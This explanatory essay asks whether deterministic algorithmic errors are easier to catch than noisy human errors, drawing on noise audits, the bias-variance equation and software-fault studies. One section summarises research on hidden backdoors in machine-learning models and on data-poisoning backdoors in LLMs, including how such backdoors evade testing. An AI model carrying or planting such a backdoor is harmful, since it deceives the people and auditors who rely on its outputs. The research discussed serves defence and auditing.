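# Are deterministic AI errors easier to catch than noisy human errors?

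## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Hospitals, employers, courts and insurers use software for many judgments that people once made unaided, such as which patients need extra care or which applicants deserve an interview. Both people and software make mistakes in these judgments. Some economists and psychologists argue that the software's mistakes are easier to find and fix, because an investigator can test software as often as needed and get consistent results, while people disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments.

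*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a 2019 New York Times column by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, states the argument most plainly. It compares two studies of racial discrimination that he co-wrote, published fifteen years apart. One found that hiring managers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. The other found that a widely used health-care algorithm rated Black patients as lower risks than equally sick white patients.

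Mullainathan concluded that discrimination by algorithm "can be more readily discovered and more easily fixed" than discrimination by people. People change their explanations of their own behaviour and construct them after the fact, so asking the hiring managers would have settled little. Examining the algorithm was a statistical exercise, much like asking it "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody has a dependable way to change hiring managers' minds, and training against implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. By contrast, the researchers had already built a prototype correction for the algorithm, and so had the manufacturer.

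Mullainathan made his claim conditional on regulation. In a 2018 paper with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, he had argued that algorithms could help to reduce discrimination given "proper regulation", and the column adds that the United States did not have it. Such regulation would require firms to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, roughly as financial firms already keep trading records, and it would need a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine the data. In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a talk he gave nine months before the column, Mullainathan (2019) had made the same demand and remarked that anyone who meant to discriminate should avoid algorithms if the law required them to store everything. He also said in the talk that outsiders rarely get to study a commercial algorithm from the inside, as his team had. The claim is therefore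 about what an auditor with access can do, and it is much weaker for a program whose owner keeps the records private or keeps none.

### An older version from software engineering

Programmers had a similar intuition decades earlier. Gray (1985) analysed the failures of a commercial fault-tolerant system and observed that faults in software already in use are often "soft", or transient. His technical report for the computer maker Tandem, *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, is the earliest source that Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, gives for "Heisenbug", a fault that disappears when a programmer tries to examine it and that can escape detection for years. The opposite is a "Bohrbug", a solid fault that Gray calls "easily detected by standard techniques, and hence boring". If testers catch the repeatable faults before release, the elusive ones remain, which fits what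 Gray saw in the field.

That does support the claim, but it comes from a setting that favors it. Gray was writing about why computers stop, which anyone can see, whereas a risk score that is too low looks like any other risk score.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

Psychologists came to the question by distinguishing two components of error, bias and noise. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, explains them with teams at a shooting range. One team is biased because its shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because of a bent gunsight. Another is noisy because its shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye, with no lean in any direction. A team can also be both biased and noisy.

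Bias here means the average error of a set of judgments. It need not involve race or sex, although discrimination often takes the form of a bias that differs between groups. The health algorithm, for example, understated the needs of Black patients on average. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments that ought to be identical. Disagreement among film critics doesn't count as noise, because people don't mind it.

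The two add up in a simple way. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called the equation completely trivial and yet extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Each error is the average error *b* (the bias) plus a deviation *d* from that average, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². When these squares are averaged over all the judgments, the middle term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. This leaves the square of the bias plus the average squared deviation, which is the square of the noise, since noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

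Suppose the correct premium for an insurance policy is $1,000, and three offices each produce four quotes for it. Office A uses a program, and the other two rely on people.

| Office | Quotes ($) | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,050, 1,050, 1,050, 1,050 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 + 0 = 2,500 |
| B | 950, 950, 1,050, 1,050 | 0 | 50 | 0 + 2,500 = 2,500 |
| C | 990, 990, 1,070, 1,070 | 30 | 40 | 900 + 1,600 = 2,500 |

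By this measure the offices are equally inaccurate. The equation accounts for the size of errors but not for how hard they are to find, which is what this dispute is about.

Noise has three types, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* offers an example of each:

- Level noise is variation in people's average judgments, as when some judges sentence bank robbers more severely than other judges do.
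- Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, as when underwriters price one specific policy differently.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

Software reduces these types of noise in two ways. An insurer that replaces its underwriters with one program removes the level and pattern noise between them because one program now makes every judgment, even if its answers are partly random. Only determinism, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, removes the program's counterpart of occasion noise. Neither reduces the differences between two insurers that have bought different programs.

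Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, applied the argument to government agencies. He wrote that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors, though they can still encode discrimination through their inputs or through the outcome they predict. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, a critique of Sunstein, accepted most of the theory but argued that agencies would misuse algorithms if they ignored the empirical and technical complications. Sunstein's claim that algorithms make fewer errors is different from Mullainathan's claim that their errors are easier to find and repair. An algorithm could be more accurate than the people it replaced and still make mistakes that nobody finds.

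### Deterministic, systematic and correlated errors

Talk of machines repeating their mistakes runs together three properties that need not occur together.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but its errors need not be systematic or correlated across inputs. For example, a clerk who looks up the same income twice in a printed tax table gets the same figure both times, right or wrong. If the table has a few scattered misprints with no common cause, finding one doesn't help the clerk find the others.

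A systematic error recurs across a class of cases because the cases share a cause. Discrimination in hiring can be systematic without being deterministic: employers may be biased against a group of applicants, yet an identical résumé may get a call from one employer and not from another. If employers decide separately, their errors are also uncorrelated once that shared bias is accounted for. This makes the discrimination hard to investigate. Mullainathan noted that his own résumé study found discrimination on average but did not show that any one firm was at fault.

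Correlated errors occur together, across cases or across decision makers, more often than they would if they were independent. For example, if a stray shadow hides a fracture on an X-ray film, three radiologists who read the film separately may all miss it. Their errors are correlated because they all read the same film. The readings are not deterministic, because any of the radiologists might have spotted the fracture on another day. The error also doesn't recur across a class of patients, because the shadow appears only on that film.

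The health algorithm combined all of these properties. A scoring formula gives the same patient record the same score. This one systematically understated the needs of Black patients, and the single cause was its designers' use of spending on care as a measure of sickness. Many health systems used it, so the same errors occurred together across the country. It is about as favourable a case for the claim as one could choose, but these properties can occur separately, and each helps in a different way. Determinism lets an investigator replay a decision with one input changed. A systematic cause produces a pattern to find and leaves one thing to repair. When users share a supplier, a single correction can reach all of them.

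A large language model (LLM), a newer kind of AI system that learns to predict text, usually picks its words partly at random. It can still lean the same way on a whole class of questions, and an auditor can measure that lean by asking many times and averaging the answers. This takes more work than auditing a deterministic system.

### Four steps in catching an error

"Catching" an error also covers several tasks: noticing that something may be wrong, measuring how large the error is and whom it affects, tracing its cause, and correcting it. The comparison between people and machines may differ for each task.

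Mullainathan ended his talk by saying that algorithms are easier to audit, their problems are easier to diagnose and fixes are easier to scale. These advantages concern measuring, tracing and correcting errors, not noticing them. In the health case, the researchers went looking for a disparity, and by then vendors were already applying algorithms of that kind to more than 100 million people.

Human errors may be easier to notice than AI errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), security specialist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that human mistakes are more predictable. People tend to err at the edges of what they know, in clusters, when tired or distracted, and often while admitting ignorance. Institutions have built checks around these habits, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments. LLM mistakes, they say, are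 spread across topics with no obvious clustering and are stated with full confidence. Schneier and Sanders give no measurements, and they concede part of Mullainathan's case by recommending that users ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words, which people would not tolerate.

Mullainathan's later work supports the same conclusion about this step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether that changed their expectations about another, collecting 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. They then compared those expectations with what models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because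 a short interaction had left people overconfident in them. Those models are now several generations old, but the result shows that ordinary users, who see a few answers and guess at the rest, do not share an auditor's ability to question a system.

Errors that are easy to measure can still be hard to correct. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spent years in the movement to make algorithms fair and has since become a critic of its approach. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) agrees that disparities are relatively straightforward to quantify in a centralised automated system, compared with the scattered human practices it replaces. Yet he found it surprisingly hard to identify many harms that had been adequately remedied by treating them as discrimination. Often the disparity was a symptom of a broken institution, or the people affected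 had no means of appeal, and adjusting the program would fix neither problem. He also points out that vendors of hiring software advertise discrimination audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the software predicts job performance at all.

Mullainathan had recognized part of this difficulty. He said that when Amazon dropped a résumé-screening program that disfavoured women, many people considered it a victory, but the hiring process that had produced the program was still in place.

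### The main objections

Beyond these differences between steps, the claim faces three general objections.

Repeated errors look like correct answers. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to seeing only the back of a target, where a tight cluster on the bull's-eye looks the same as a tight cluster beside it. Similarly, a manager in Office A who has four identical quotes but doesn't know the right premium can't tell whether the quotes are correct.

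Modern AI is often not deterministic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied the same split between bias and variance to repeated runs of AI models. It found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variation between runs.

A fault in a shared program also affects everyone it scores, while one hiring manager's mistakes affect only the applicants that manager sees. This danger grows when many decision makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, a situation called algorithmic monoculture.

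## In principle, which is easier to detect: a repeated error or a random one?

Random errors are easier to detect when the investigator lacks ground truth, meaning correct answers to check the decisions against, because they lead to different decisions about the same case. If the investigator has ground truth, neither kind is easier to detect, but a repeated error is much easier to trace to its cause.

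An office grants or refuses 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 of them, or 5%, wrong. In one version of the office, a machine wrongly refuses all 500 claims from people with two employers and decides the rest correctly. In the other, clerks decide the claims and err at random. Each clerk has a 5% chance of misjudging any claim, regardless of its features or the other clerks' mistakes.

### Deciding the same claims twice

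Suppose the manager suspects trouble but doesn't know the right answers. She can ask the office to decide 200 of the claims again, giving each to a different clerk who hasn't seen the earlier decision. Two clerks disagree when exactly one of them errs. The chance that the first errs and the second doesn't is 0.05 × 0.95, and the reverse is equally likely, so she should expect this many disagreements:

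2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 200 = 19

The machine makes the same decisions when it is run again on the same 200 claims, so the two runs never disagree, even though about 10 of the decisions are wrong.

The clerks' disagreements also tell the manager where to look, since each of the 19 claims has one right decision and one wrong one. A second clerk repeats the first clerk's error only one time in 20, so the exercise exposes about 95% of the errors in the original decisions. It even gives her the error rate. If clerks err independently with probability *p*, the share of claims on which they disagree is *d* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), and therefore

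*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

With 19 disagreements in 200 claims, *d* is 0.095 and *p* comes out at 5%. (The equation has a second solution, 95%, which the manager can dismiss only by assuming that her clerks are usually right.)

This works because the clerks have no errors in common. Suppose instead that a badly worded form misleads every clerk on 250 of the 10,000 claims, and only the other 250 errors are random. The expected number of disagreements falls to about 10, and the formula gives an error rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. Comparing decisions reveals the clerks' random errors but not their shared bias or the machine's. It would also miss an LLM's self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked.

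### The back of the target

The manager who compares two rounds of decisions is looking at what Kahneman and colleagues call the back of the target, where she can see the scatter of the shots but not the bull's-eye. An investigator can therefore measure noise without knowing the size of the bias or the right answer, even when that answer is unknowable. Researchers can study how much physicians disagree about a patient without knowing the correct diagnosis, and they can compare executives' forecasts for a film that no studio ever made.

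By the argument so far, human errors are easier to notice than machine errors, but Kahneman also thought that people rarely notice noise. He told The Conversation that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, only in a set of judgments, and that it tends to go undiscussed because it is hard to think about statistically. The benefits office normally gives each claim to one clerk, so the claimant and the manager each see only one decision. The 19 disagreements come to light only if somebody pays for the second round.

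Even when several people consider the same case, the process often hides their differences. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony described a meeting where the boss speaks first and everyone else gradually converges on the boss's answer. Kahneman thought that case conferences, where colleagues discuss one problem, could be ideal for measuring noise if each person first judged the material alone, but typically one person prepares the case and gives the others something to agree with. He added that many organisations have evidence of noise and would rather not look at it, because it makes people look bad and nobody quite knows how to intervene.

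Noise therefore has the advantage of being easy to measure once an investigator decides to look for it. The manager needs 200 extra decisions from her clerks, which takes staff time. Rerunning the machine takes very little time or money, but it can only show that the machine is consistent.

### Checking against ground truth

Suppose a specialist works out the correct decision for 200 claims drawn at random. She should expect about 10 errors, and will usually find between 4 and 16, whether clerks or the machine made the decisions. Each claim in her sample has a 5% chance of being wrong either way, so repetition doesn't make the machine's errors more likely to turn up.

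Repetition does make errors easier to explain. All 10 of the machine's errors in the sample concern people with two employers. Only 5% of claims have that feature, so the chance that 10 unrelated errors would all share it is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Smaller samples are less conclusive than they look. Three unrelated errors would all share a given feature this rare only once in 8,000 times, but a specialist who searched 1,000 independent features of this kind would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one such coincidence. A few more errors with the same feature would remove the doubt.

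The clerks' errors have no such pattern, so the specialist knows that they make mistakes but has little idea why. Similarly, Kahneman and colleagues observed that when a shooting team's shots consistently miss in the same direction, the pattern suggests a cause, but when the shots are scattered, no interesting hypothesis comes to mind.

Because the machine is deterministic, she can test the explanation by taking one wrongly refused claim, changing only the number of employers from two to one, and running the machine again. If the machine now grants the claim, that field made the difference. If the form has 40 fields, she can try changing each of them in 40 runs, although a fault that depends on a combination of fields would take more. The same experiment is much slower with clerks, because she would need many of them to judge each version. Two clerks disagree about an unchanged claim 9.5%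 of the time, so a different decision on the altered claim might have nothing to do with the change.

Finding the machine's errors also helps her correct others like them. Once she knows what the machine gets wrong, she can search the records for people with two employers and correct all 500 claims, including about 490 that she never checked. If she finds 10 errors by clerks, she can correct only those 10 claims. To find most of the other 490, the office would have to decide the remaining 9,800 claims again and then settle about 930 disagreements.

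This works only if the office recorded the right feature. If the machine's errors came from something the files don't contain, such as a default value that the program filled in and then discarded, the specialist could have 10 errors with a common cause and see nothing that connects them.

Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) draw the same practical distinction for medical software in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*. They advise teams whose programs extract facts from patients' notes to work first on systematic errors, such as a term missing from the program's dictionary, because "a single fix resolves many failures at once". Random errors, such as those caused by novel misspellings, have no single root cause, and adding a special rule for each one eventually makes the program worse elsewhere. They advise teams to describe and document these errors, then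 decide whether the remaining error rate is tolerable. They put LLM hallucinations in neither group. A model can invent a plausible detail that has no basis in the patient's notes, and reviewers have to compare its output with the notes to catch the error.

### Partial substitutes for ground truth

Finding a repeated error usually requires ground truth, but an investigator who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes catch one by knowing that certain answers are impossible.

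Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, faced this problem when they used software to collect measurements of crystals from published papers. If several independent papers report the same quantity, a random misreading stands out from the other values and is outvoted. But the software may misread a unit the same way in every paper that uses it, or later papers may copy an early mistake. The wrong values can then outnumber the right ones. Manoj and colleagues conclude that no purely statistical method can separate such an error from the truth, and the investigator needs physics or a record of where each number came from.

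A crystal's symmetry forces some of its coefficients to be zero, so a non-zero value for one of them is a mistake even if every paper in the collection agrees on it. The team's software had already rejected or held back 402 of 816 candidate values. The team compared 112 of the accepted values, all from three benchmark papers, with a hand-checked reference and found that 30 were defective. Simple checks that needed no reference, chiefly symmetry rules for every class of crystal, caught 21 of the 30. The team found the other nine only by using the reference.

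The benefits office has rules too. No payment may exceed the legal maximum, so a program can look for payments that do without knowing what each claimant should have received. A wrongful refusal usually breaks no such rule. The manager might notice from the machine's decisions alone that it refuses everyone with two employers. But a law that excluded those people would produce the same pattern, so she has reason to check the refusals but hasn't yet found an error.

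### Rare triggers

The machine's fault in the example is easy to find partly because it is common. If a fault affects a fraction *q* of inputs, *n* independent, randomly chosen tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is small, a tester needs about 3/*q* tests for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once.

| Share of inputs affected | Random tests needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 200 tests all miss it |
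|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 98% |

Determinism doesn't appear in the formula. A fault may occur every single time its trigger is present and still escape, because the trigger never came up in testing. Nor can the tester make progress by repeating tests. A clerk who reads a claim again has a fresh chance of making a mistake, but a deterministic machine that handled a claim correctly will handle it correctly again, so nearly 30,000 tests means nearly 30,000 separately drawn claims. That is three times the office's entire caseload. Unless the fault makes the program crash or produce something absurd, each test also needs ground truth. (Tests for discrimination have a sample-size problem of their own, because they compare error or approval rates between groups.)

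In an office with 10,000 claims, a fault this rare would affect about one person, and the manager might reasonably accept the risk. A program that judged 100 million people would get 10,000 of them wrong because of the same fault, and a random test would be no more likely to find it.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists 55 serious software incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in spacecraft and aircraft. One occurred in 2007, on the first deployment of the F-22, an American fighter jet. Crossing the International Date Line crashed its computer systems, and the aircraft lost navigation and communication. No number of test flights on one side of the line could have revealed the problem.

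Good testers try extreme values, odd combinations and situations that the designers may have forgotten, rather than choosing inputs purely at random. Prokop recommends this kind of testing because she judged that 40% of the incidents arose from missing code, such as instructions for an unanticipated situation. Testers who only compare the existing code with its written requirements are unlikely to notice what is missing from both. Deliberate testing can find a rare trigger much faster than the formula suggests, but only if the tester thinks of the right sort of input.

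### Faults that somebody has hidden

The calculation also assumes that nobody designed the trigger to escape testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But a dishonest firm could have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, guarantee approval. The firm could then sell the necessary changes to applicants.

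Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a firm can hide a backdoor in a program from anyone who tests it by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. The method relies on digital signatures, codes that are easy to verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Roughly, the altered program behaves like the original unless an input contains a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the two programs differ would be as hard as forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no feasible amount of computing can do. A tester who obtained some working examples still couldn't make a new one. For certain simple kinds of model, they also proved that a tester can inspect the whole program and its training data and still be unable to tell that it has a backdoor. All of these proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

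The person with the key can activate a backdoor of this kind every time, but the trigger is so rare that anyone else would need impractically many random tests to find it, and cleverly chosen tests don't help either.

The danger appears smaller when attackers can only add falsely labelled examples to a model's training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if a training procedure can teach the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger, it could teach a defender's model the same thing. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and reconstruct the rule. Kaneko tried this on four LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no configuration produced a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated reconstruction.

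The labelled examples are a substantial requirement, however, because the defender must already have inputs that trigger the backdoor and know which ones they are. Kaneko acknowledges that full access to the model doesn't by itself provide these examples. His result also doesn't cover the attackers Goldwasser and colleagues considered, who tamper with the randomness used in training or alter the finished model directly.

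These results concern sabotage, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to detect. The results do mean that a buyer who distrusts the supplier can't rely on testing the program's outputs, no matter how many inputs the buyer can try.

### Repeatable and elusive software bugs

Software engineers have compared repeatable and elusive errors for decades. Gray called the repeatable ones Bohrbugs and the elusive ones Heisenbugs, and tried to count them. He examined the error logs of the spooler, a program built from paired processes, on several dozen Tandem systems. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner tried the same operation again. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too, which happened with only one of 132 faults.

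This fits Gray's proposal that reviews, testing and months of use remove most of the bugs that fail on every retry and leave the intermittent ones.

Later counts found many more repeatable bugs. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. They agreed that testers can easily isolate and remove Bohrbugs. For the elusive kind, they used the broader term "Mandelbug", meaning a fault whose causes are so complex that it seems to occur at random. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, report that 61.4% of the 520 faults in the NASA study were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs.

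In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, Chillarege (2011) estimated that roughly 20–40% of the bugs in one product already in use were Mandelbugs, which don't reliably repeat. Their share seemed to fall as the product aged, whereas it should have risen if users and engineers had steadily removed the repeatable bugs and left the Mandelbugs. Chillarege warned against generalising from a single product, but his figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that almost all repeatable bugs disappear before release.

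Part of the difference comes from what each researcher counted. Gray's logs included only cases where a process detected a fault and stopped, so they missed any process that calculated a wrong result and carried on. In Prokop's collection, 85% of the incidents involved wrong output and only 15% involved software that stopped or gave no output. She judged that restarting the computer would have cured just one of the 47 wrong-output cases. Her judgments were subjective, and people are more likely to record a lost spacecraft than a glitch that went away after a restart, so these proportions don't describe software in general. But the incidents show that faults that persist after a restart can survive testing and cause serious harm.

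The selection effect is therefore real but limited. Testing removes repeatable bugs if testers happen to try the input that triggers them and can recognise the result as wrong. A crash on a common input meets both conditions, but a plausible, incorrect number on an unusual input may meet neither.

Prokop thought a restart would have cured only one of the wrong-output cases, the failure of an American Patriot missile-defence system in 1991. Weiss and colleagues describe how a small rounding error grew the longer the system ran, until the system misjudged the path of an incoming Iraqi missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The arithmetic was deterministic, but an engineer who gave a freshly started system the same target would have seen it work properly, because the outcome also depended on how long the computer had been running. Many elusive bugs similarly depend on the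 computer's memory, or on the order in which it happens to carry out several tasks at once, so they look random to anyone who doesn't control those things. An investigator can replay a decision only if somebody has recorded everything that affected it.

Engineers who can reproduce a failure have a good way to trace it. Weiss and colleagues explain that programmers commonly pause a program, inspect its internal values, and run it again with an earlier pause until they reach the original mistake. This method requires the program to behave the same way each time. With an elusive bug, the program may also overwrite the first incorrect value before any symptom appears, leaving no evidence of where the trouble began.

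Users can often get past elusive bugs without understanding them. Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, point out that the features that make these bugs hard to test for also create opportunities for recovery. According to Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024), in *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, engineers successfully use simple remedies such as trying again, rebooting or switching to an identical copy of the program. An identical copy doesn't help with a Bohrbug, because it fails on the same input. Similarly, if three clerks at the benefits office decided every claim independently and the majority prevailed, the error rate would fall from 5% to about 0.7%, but running the machine three times on every claim would leave its error rate at 5%.

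## How noisy are human decisions?

In the benefits office example, two clerks disagreed about fewer than one claim in ten, and their mistakes had no common cause. Many real professionals disagree far more often. They also tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a second opinion catches fewer errors than the example suggests.

### The insurance audit

Kahneman traced his interest in noise to a noise audit at an insurance company. In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases independently so that researchers can measure how much their judgments differ. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) reprints his account of the design. The company wrote realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and about 50 specialists set a premium for each. For any two specialists, Kahneman divided the difference between their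 premiums by the average of the two.

In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of their $13,100 average. The median difference in the audit was also 55%, whereas the company's executives had expected about 10%. Kahneman and his co-authors later asked 828 executives from various industries the same kind of question, and 10% was again the most common answer, according to the economist Arnold Kling's review of *Noise* for Econlib. The audited company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%, according to strategy+business. *The Noisy Business of the Law and Insurance Claims*, an article by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says that a repeat of the underwriting study at another insurer found a difference closer to 60%.

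These errors don't cancel out. Even if the insurer's average quote is right, it loses money on policies it prices too low and loses customers when it prices them too high.

### Judges with identical case files

Researchers have given judges identical cases since the 1970s. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 short case descriptions, according to Kahneman and colleagues, quoted in *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on the lawyer's blog Simple Justice. The judges agreed unanimously on imprisonment in only three cases, according to UChicago News. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a sentencing study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

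Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, distrusts evidence from hypothetical cases. He told the Cambridge Institute of Criminology that a busy judge might spend five minutes on one with nothing at stake, so researchers could mistake inattention for real inconsistency.

*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) uses a better test, Poland's exam for early-career judges. Each of 232 candidates read the same court file of more than 100 pages, then had six and a half hours to write a sentencing judgment and justify it. Their careers depended on the result. For one offender, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore have chosen different types of punishment about 61% of the time. Those who agreed on the type often disagreed about the amount, and prison terms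 ranged from a few months to several years.

The candidates all had similar experience, so differences in seniority can't explain much of the spread. But they were beginners, and judges who have worked together for years may have learned shared local norms.

Figures from real courts look smaller. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith compared US federal judges with similar caseloads in 1986–87 and found that two typical judges' average sentences differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. But comparing averages misses much of the noise. If one judge is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs while a colleague is the opposite, their averages may be identical even though they would disagree about almost every defendant. Anderson and colleagues measured differences in averages, known as level noise. Studies with identical files also pick up disagreements like the one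 over fraud and drugs, known as pattern noise, which Kahneman and colleagues consider the larger of the two in many systems.

### Asylum

Some of the widest gaps between judges are in US immigration courts. TRAC, a nonprofit research project, publishes each judge's record over six years. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York City, the highest rate was 92.4% and the lowest 2.6%.

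These judges are the extremes of their courts, so two typical colleagues would differ less. They may also have heard different kinds of cases, and applicants' nationality, legal representation and detention all affect the results. *Refugee Roulette*, which Kahneman and colleagues cite, largely avoided the second problem by using cases that a court had assigned to its judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

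### Disagreeing with oneself

When two underwriters set different premiums for the same case, part of the gap may come from lasting differences between them, and part may be occasion noise, the variation in each person's own judgment from day to day. Researchers can separate the two only by giving the same person the same case twice, preferably far enough apart that the person has forgotten it.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, tested whether 72 examiners would repeat their own decisions. Each examiner compared pairs of prints, one of the kind found at crime scenes and one from a known person, and decided whether they came from the same finger or different fingers, or whether the comparison was inconclusive. About seven months later, each examiner received 25 of the same pairs again without being told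 they were repeats.

| First decision | Examiner's rating of the comparison | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Same finger | Difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Different fingers | Easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Different fingers | Difficult | 70% | 50% |

When fingerprint examiners changed their decisions, most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive". When the prints came from different fingers, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Much of the apparent difference between examiners was therefore inconsistency within each examiner.

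Radiologists can be just as inconsistent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the original reports. They disagreed in some major way with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. The gap between these figures may be chance, given so few scans, but the radiologists showed no sign of agreeing more with themselves than with their colleagues. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists judged 65 lung scans as normal or abnormal on two occasions, and each contradicted 11 to 21 of their own first readings.

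People judge more consistently in some other tasks. In *Interreader and Intrareader Reproducibility of 18F-Flotufolastat Image Interpretation*, specialists reread prostate cancer scans after at least four weeks, and each reader reached the same overall result as in their first reading for at least 86% of patients.

### How noise hides individual errors

If the two judges in *Refugee Roulette* had heard exactly the same cases and still granted 5% and 88% of them, they would have decided at least 83% of the cases differently. If each case had one correct answer, at least one of the judges would have been wrong more than 41% of the time. But the grant rates alone don't show which judge that was or which applicants received the wrong decision.

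Reading the decisions one by one may not reveal the noise. Every Polish candidate justified their sentence at length, and a reader who saw only one of those judgments might find it reasonable. Uhl points out that a judge can be the harshest in the district without knowing it, because each judge assumes that the others sentence the same way. Sibony similarly says in *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* (Becker's Hospital Review) that people can't imagine how much noise there is because they don't expect others to see the world differently.

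An unusual decision may also be the right response to an unusual case. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares judges only with colleagues in the same courthouse, because a longer average sentence elsewhere might reflect more serious crimes. Even when the truth is later known, it can be hard to tell whether someone made a mistake, because what looks obvious in hindsight may have been hard to see at the time. Brady cites a review of old mammograms from women who were later found to have breast cancer. Radiologists who reread them without knowing this saw signs of cancer in 41%, while those who knew what doctors had later found saw signs in 75%.

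Discrimination can hide in the same way. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, used the random assignment of felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, to compare how judges treated Black and white defendants. The gap in treatment varied between judges by more than chance would explain. A court-wide average would not show these differences, and a noise audit might count one judge's particular harshness toward Black defendants as ordinary disagreement between judges.

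### Using disagreement to find mistakes

Institutions have nevertheless found ways to use the differences between people. In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 mammograms for which neither reader knew the other's opinion. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screenings and 97.2% of later ones.

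These percentages are high mainly because most women have no sign of cancer. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 6,856 of the women at that screening or by the end of the next one. Both readers had wanted to recall 3,251 of these women, and they had disagreed about another 680. Neither had wanted to recall the remaining 2,925, although some of those cancers developed or became visible only later.

The 680 cases are the benefit of having two readers who differ. In a larger set of screenings, Taylor-Phillips found that the second reader alone caught 627 of 7,055 cancers, or about 9%. But disagreement helps only if it leads to the right decision. At least 392 of the women flagged by one or both of Quinn's readers were diagnosed after the original screening, though some may have developed a new cancer in the meantime.

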